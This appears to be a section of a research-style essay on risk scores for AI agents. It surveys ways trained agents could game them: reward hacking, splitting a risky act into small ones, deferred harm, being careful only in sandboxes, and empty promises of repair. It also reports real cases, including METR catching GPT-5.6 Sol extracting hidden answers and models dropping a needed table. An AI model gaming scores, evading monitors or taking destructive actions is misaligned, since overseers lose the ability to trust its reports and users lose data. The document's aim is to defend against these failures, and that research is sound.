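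The interface ran in four environments: a simulated refund desk, recorded retail and airline tasks, and a database. Chen compares the budgets at which it let through half of the agents' proposed actions, weighted by their class and size. The budget was 289 units for the refund desk, 576 for the retail tasks, 1,014 for the airline tasks and 6,457 for the database, a 22-fold spread. Much of the spread comes from the reserves Chen assigned, such as roughly 6,400 units for dropping a table, so it isn't an independent measure of danger. The paper's text puts the database figure above 8,000, which contradicts its table.

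Actions in the first three classes use none of the risk budget, so the budget misses some risks. Reading the colleague's private letter, for example, would not count against it. Chen keeps a separate record of reads for privacy reviews but doesn't deduct anything from the budget for them. Adding an administrator account to a database would apparently count as an additive write, so it wouldn't use any of the budget either, although it could make much worse actions possible later.

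In a live test, three models worked on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and another was to clean up old rows. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented all losses in 30 runs, one of which had a technical error. After the interface first refused an action, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further risky actions, depending on the model and task. Counting attempts would therefore distinguish between models that would all score the same on completed damage.

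With a budget of 6,500, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini each destroyed the needed table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The budget was large enough to cover the reserve, so the interface allowed the command. An operator who never wants an agent to drop such a table has to forbid that command outright, regardless of the remaining budget.

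## How could a trained agent exploit the score?

An agent trained on real outcomes earns its full reward when it deletes something without checking and happens to do no harm. A risk score penalizes that deletion equally whether or not it does harm. But the score is only an estimate, so the agent gains from anything that lowers it, even if the real risk doesn't fall. Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

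An agent can exploit the score without intending to. Training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more common, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring of several actions or models has a similar effect. Both processes select for errors in the score as well as for real safety.

### A model that exploited its tests

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden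 source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success in all three rows. The tests show that a current model will use gaps in a scoring system, and that the result can then depend heavily on how the evaluator counts the cheating. They measured ability, so they don't show that the model would exploit a risk score.

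### The lowest of ten estimates

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true risk of 20 percent. A developer reruns each action 20 times, and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. If X is the number of harmful reruns for one action, the lowest count is at least k only when all ten counts are, so

average lowest estimate = (1/20) × Σₖ P(X ≥ k)¹⁰, for k from 1 to 20

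This comes to 7.4 percent. The chosen action's true risk is almost three times its estimate, although all ten actions carry the same risk. If the developer allows any action with an estimate of 10 percent or less, at least one of the ten will qualify 90 percent of the time.

More candidates make the error worse. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate averages 1.6 percent. Rerunning each action more times reduces the error. With 200 reruns for each of the ten actions, the lowest estimate averages about 16 percent.

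This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the version for costs, where the option with the lowest estimated cost tends to cost more than its estimate. *Valuing Winners* also distinguishes finding the best option from estimating how good it is. Taking the lowest of the ten estimates is a sensible way to choose, but the 7 percent is probably too low.

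### Selecting for a simulator's mistakes

More reruns shrink the random errors in that example, but they don't correct a bias in the sandbox. If the sandbox has no payroll job, a deletion that would stop the payroll gets a low score every time, and selection will favour it over a safer action that the sandbox models correctly.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with simulated robots. At each decision, a fixed robot model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and chose the best. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as about 10 cm of noise in the predicted positions of objects, then executed the chosen movements in an accurate simulator.

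One analysis kept only the candidate movements that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the best progress score. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates each, and in 161 when the same decisions had 75 candidates each. The robot model had no access to the scores and didn't learn from them, so selection alone caused the increase.

Selection with the flawed simulators still helped slightly on average. Across all 60 test cases, the robots broke a safety constraint in 10.3 percent of episodes without selection. Choosing among 75 candidates lowered this to 4.5 percent with an accurate simulator, but only to 9.1 percent with the flawed ones, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the safety gain. Adding more candidates made safety much worse in a few tasks, but Khattar and colleagues picked those tasks because the effect was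 strong, and each result comes from only ten episodes.

One remedy is to choose randomly among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores, so that a single overestimated score matters less. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, this lowered violations from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. But the best amount of randomness differed between types of error, and a developer usually won't know which errors a sandbox has. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends similar hedging for text and derives conditions under which relying too heavily on an imperfect score to select outputs must make the results worse.

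### Dividing one risky act into small ones

Suppose in one workspace in five, exactly one of the 212 files in old_exports exists nowhere else. Deleting the folder then has a 20 percent risk of destroying a file that can't be recovered from another copy, while deleting one unread file has a risk of 0.2/212, or about 0.09 percent. A system that asks the user about any action above 1 percent would stop the folder deletion but allow 212 single deletions, which together carry the same 20 percent risk. An agent that happens to delete files one at a time gets interrupted less often, so training could teach this habit without any intent to get around the limit.

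A reward that subtracts severity times risk doesn't have this weakness. With a severity of 5, the 212 small penalties add up to 1, the same as the single penalty for deleting the folder. The weakness comes back if the developer ignores small scores or rounds them to the nearest percent.

Chen's no-splitting theorem shows how to close the loophole when charges don't simply rise in proportion to risk. The method adds up exposure, such as the total value of refunds, within a boundary that the contract defines, such as all refunds by one company in one month. A function Φ gives the total charge for each level of exposure. It starts at zero and never decreases. Each action costs the difference it makes:

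charge = Φ(exposure after the action) − Φ(exposure before it)

When an agent takes several actions, each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(E_T) − Φ(E_T₋₁)] = Φ(E_T) − Φ(E₀)

The total penalty depends only on the first and last levels of exposure. Suppose Φ is half of any exposure above $100. A single refund of $1,000 adds a penalty of $450. If the agent makes ten refunds of $100 instead, the first adds no penalty and each of the other nine adds $50, for the same total of $450.

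The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the system can observe each action's exposure, attribute it to the right boundary and update the total before calculating the charge for the next action. If two copies of an agent each refunded $100 at once, the system might calculate both charges from a total of zero. The second is that earlier actions within the boundary affect future losses only through the total exposure. Future losses can also depend on outside conditions, as long as splitting can't reset them. The second assumption fails when the order or combination of actions matters, as in the earlier example of a file leaked through a shared folder and a public link. Chen acknowledges that a clever ordering of actions can then lower the total charge.

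The theorem also covers only one boundary at a time. It doesn't stop an agent or its operator from opening new sessions, using related companies, relabelling actions or working through proxy agents. In a worked example, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) divides $1,000 of refunds among ten sessions. The first $100 in each session is free, so the total charge is $0. Chen proposes adding up the exposure of everything under common control and charging 50 cents per dollar, which comes to $500 however the refunds are divided. This assumes that the system can tell which sessions and agents belong together, which is probably the hardest part.

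The seven-class interface described earlier may have a related gap. Chen fixes the limit for small payments in advance, so an agent with a large remaining budget can't have large refunds reclassified as small. But the interface classifies each payment by its own size, so an agent could apparently issue several refunds just under the limit without using any of its budget.

### Harm that comes late or goes unmeasured

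An agent that wants to free disk space could delete old_exports immediately or set up a rule that deletes it next week. Both actions carry a 20 percent risk of harm. But if the harm check runs at the end of the episode, the rule gets a risk score of zero because it hasn't deleted anything yet. With a task reward of 1 and a severity of 5, deleting the folder now earns 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, while setting up the rule earns 1. Training will then favour the rule, even if the agent can't identify why it scores better. Training will also favour actions that damage systems the harm check doesn't inspect.

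A developer can move the sandbox's clock forward until every scheduled job has run. This would catch the deletion rule, but not the loss of a customer who leaves after three months. To look for damage that the ordinary harm check doesn't measure, the developer can run a slower, more thorough check on a random sample of actions. If the gap between the two checks' results widens during training, the agent is probably learning to do harm that the ordinary check misses.

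Broken commands can also look safe, because a command that fails does no damage. In Chen's tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid tool calls about 36 percent of the time in the larger of two runs, while three other models produced none. If invalid calls count as free, safe outcomes, an operator may save money by using a worse model. Chen calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an operator would lose about $5,800 per step with a reliable model, because the average charge for risk is about $7,100 and a successful step is assumed to be worth only $1,350. With a model that never produced a valid call, the operator would lose only $500 per step. Chen proposes sending invalid calls to a person and charging a fee for each one. In training, a large enough reward for completing tasks serves the same purpose.

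### Careful only in reruns

Models that recognize tests can distort a risk estimate even if nobody trains on it. Choosing between agents by their scores can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer compares several versions of an agent, and one of them reviews its deletions carefully in anything resembling a sandbox but not in ordinary work. This version gets the same risk score as one that is careful everywhere. If the developer also prefers agents that work quickly for real users, they will pick the version that is careful only in sandboxes, because it skips that review in ordinary work.

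That version might only have learned to associate certain cues with care. A worse possibility is an agent that works out how developers will use the score and behaves well in order to be released. Unlike the first case, this requires intent, and such an agent could adapt when the developer removes one cue. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and said that much of its misbehaviour was easy to detect. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

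### Credit for the agent's own repairs

When the same agent continues after a deletion, its repairs lower the score. The earlier score of 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 came from an agent that left the file lost in 70 percent of reruns. If the agent learns through more training to restore the file in all but 5 percent of reruns, the score falls to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, although the agent still deletes folders without looking.

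If the agent repairs its mistakes just as reliably in real use, the lower score is fair. But the score can be too low even if nobody deceives anyone. If users close half of all real sessions right after the deletion, before the agent can repair anything, the real risk is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.105, about ten times the score.

A harm check that uses a language model could also give credit for a promise. An agent might delete a folder and write that it will check the backups later, and the model might mark the episode as harmless. An agent that makes such promises with no plan to keep them is being deceptive, but training could also reinforce the phrase just because it earns a better score. The simplest defence is to count only repairs that have happened, and to score the deletion with a fixed continuation policy that the agent can't influence through training.

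Rewarding the agent for each repair would create another loophole. If deleting a file carried a penalty of 0.14 and restoring it carried a reward of 0.20, an agent could gain 0.06 each time it deleted and restored the same file. Chen's rule of giving no credit for actions that reduce risk avoids this.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes the incentive for one kind of exploitation, in which an early action sets up a high reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take actions that lead to high rewards at any later point in the episode. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which depends on how useful the action seems for the future. The overseer gives this approval without observing what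 the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small environments.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and received a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests.
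- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, despite a monitor that penalized any mention of it. With MONA, it did not.
- **Blocking a camera.** An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward.

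Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the original project's data for the camera task, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA. With MONA, it behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too limited to justify this drawback. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single action. If an overseer underestimates the risk of deleting old_exports blindly, the agent will still learn to do it.

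In one experiment on the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgment with a simulation in which a frozen model finished each episode, and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the hints. A risk score based on sampled continuations has the same structure, so an agent can exploit it even when the continuation policy is fixed, if the agent's action can influence what that policy does next.

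Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by safety. They put predictions by the overseer first and simulated outcomes in which the AI itself continues fifth, just above recreating ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who wants MONA's protection should therefore have an overseer predict the risk of each action, and use reruns afterwards to check the overseer's accuracy.

It is unclear how well an overseer made from a trained model would do. In Heath's best run with such an overseer, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath blames insufficient training, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million.

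### How well other defences work

Fresh reruns can correct the optimizer's curse. After choosing from the ten actions, the developer discards the old estimate and reruns the chosen action 20 more times, which adds only a tenth more reruns. The new estimate averages 20 percent, the action's true risk. But this correction works only if the agent can't try again after a bad score. An action with a 20 percent risk has a 7 percent chance of showing at most one harmful result in 20 reruns, and a 51 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. Fresh reruns in the same sandbox also repeat its biases.

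A developer can instead judge each action by an upper confidence bound, the highest risk that is still consistent with the reruns. After 20 harmless reruns, the 95 percent bound is 14 percent. For a single action with a 20 percent risk, the bound is too low only 1 percent of the time, but for the best-looking of ten such actions it is too low 11 percent of the time. Using a 99.5 percent bound allows for the ten comparisons and raises the bound after 20 harmless reruns to 23 percent. However, perfectly safe actions also get a bound of 23 percent until the developer reruns them more times. Chen also warns that bounds calibrated on past actions generally lose their guarantee when the agent chooses actions in response to them.

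Withholding some perturbations from training can reveal whether the agent has merely learned patterns in the training sandbox. For example, a developer might vary file contents and recipients during training but change permissions and timing only in testing. Suppose the average risk score starts at 14 percent for both groups, then falls to 2 percent for the training perturbations and 11 percent for the withheld ones, so most of the improvement hasn't carried over. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the withheld score improves too, that score gradually stops being independent evidence.

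Random audits of live actions are the best defence against harm that appears late, harm the score doesn't measure, and agents that recognize tests. The developer picks actions after they have happened and investigates them thoroughly, so the agent has no test to recognize. But audits come after the damage, and they often miss rare problems. A check of 300 actions has only a 26 percent chance of finding a harm that occurs once in 1,000 actions.

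To deter cheating, a penalty must be at least as large as the gain divided by the chance of detection. Chen proves this for operators who declare a reliable model and secretly run a cheaper one. If the switch saves $200 and the insurer detects it 30 percent of the time, the penalty must be at least $667. By the same reasoning, if an agent gains 0.05 in reward by skipping a check and audits catch this 1 percent of the time, the penalty must be at least 5. No penalty works if the audits can't detect the problem. An agent will learn from penalties only if the developer uses the audit results in training.

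The most cautious option is to use risk scores for evaluation but never for training. METR praises OpenAI for similarly not training against its models' written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. A developer who keeps the scores out of training gives up a reward that is less random than real outcomes. Choosing which version to release by its score still favors versions that benefit from errors in the score, although choosing among ten versions does this far less than thousands of training updates would.

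A compromise is to have separate teams build two sandboxes, each with its own perturbed copies, stand-ins and harm checks, then train on scores from one and evaluate with the other. An agent that has learned to exploit the first sandbox's mistakes should get worse scores in the second. But if neither team knows about the payroll job, deleting it will get a low risk score in both.
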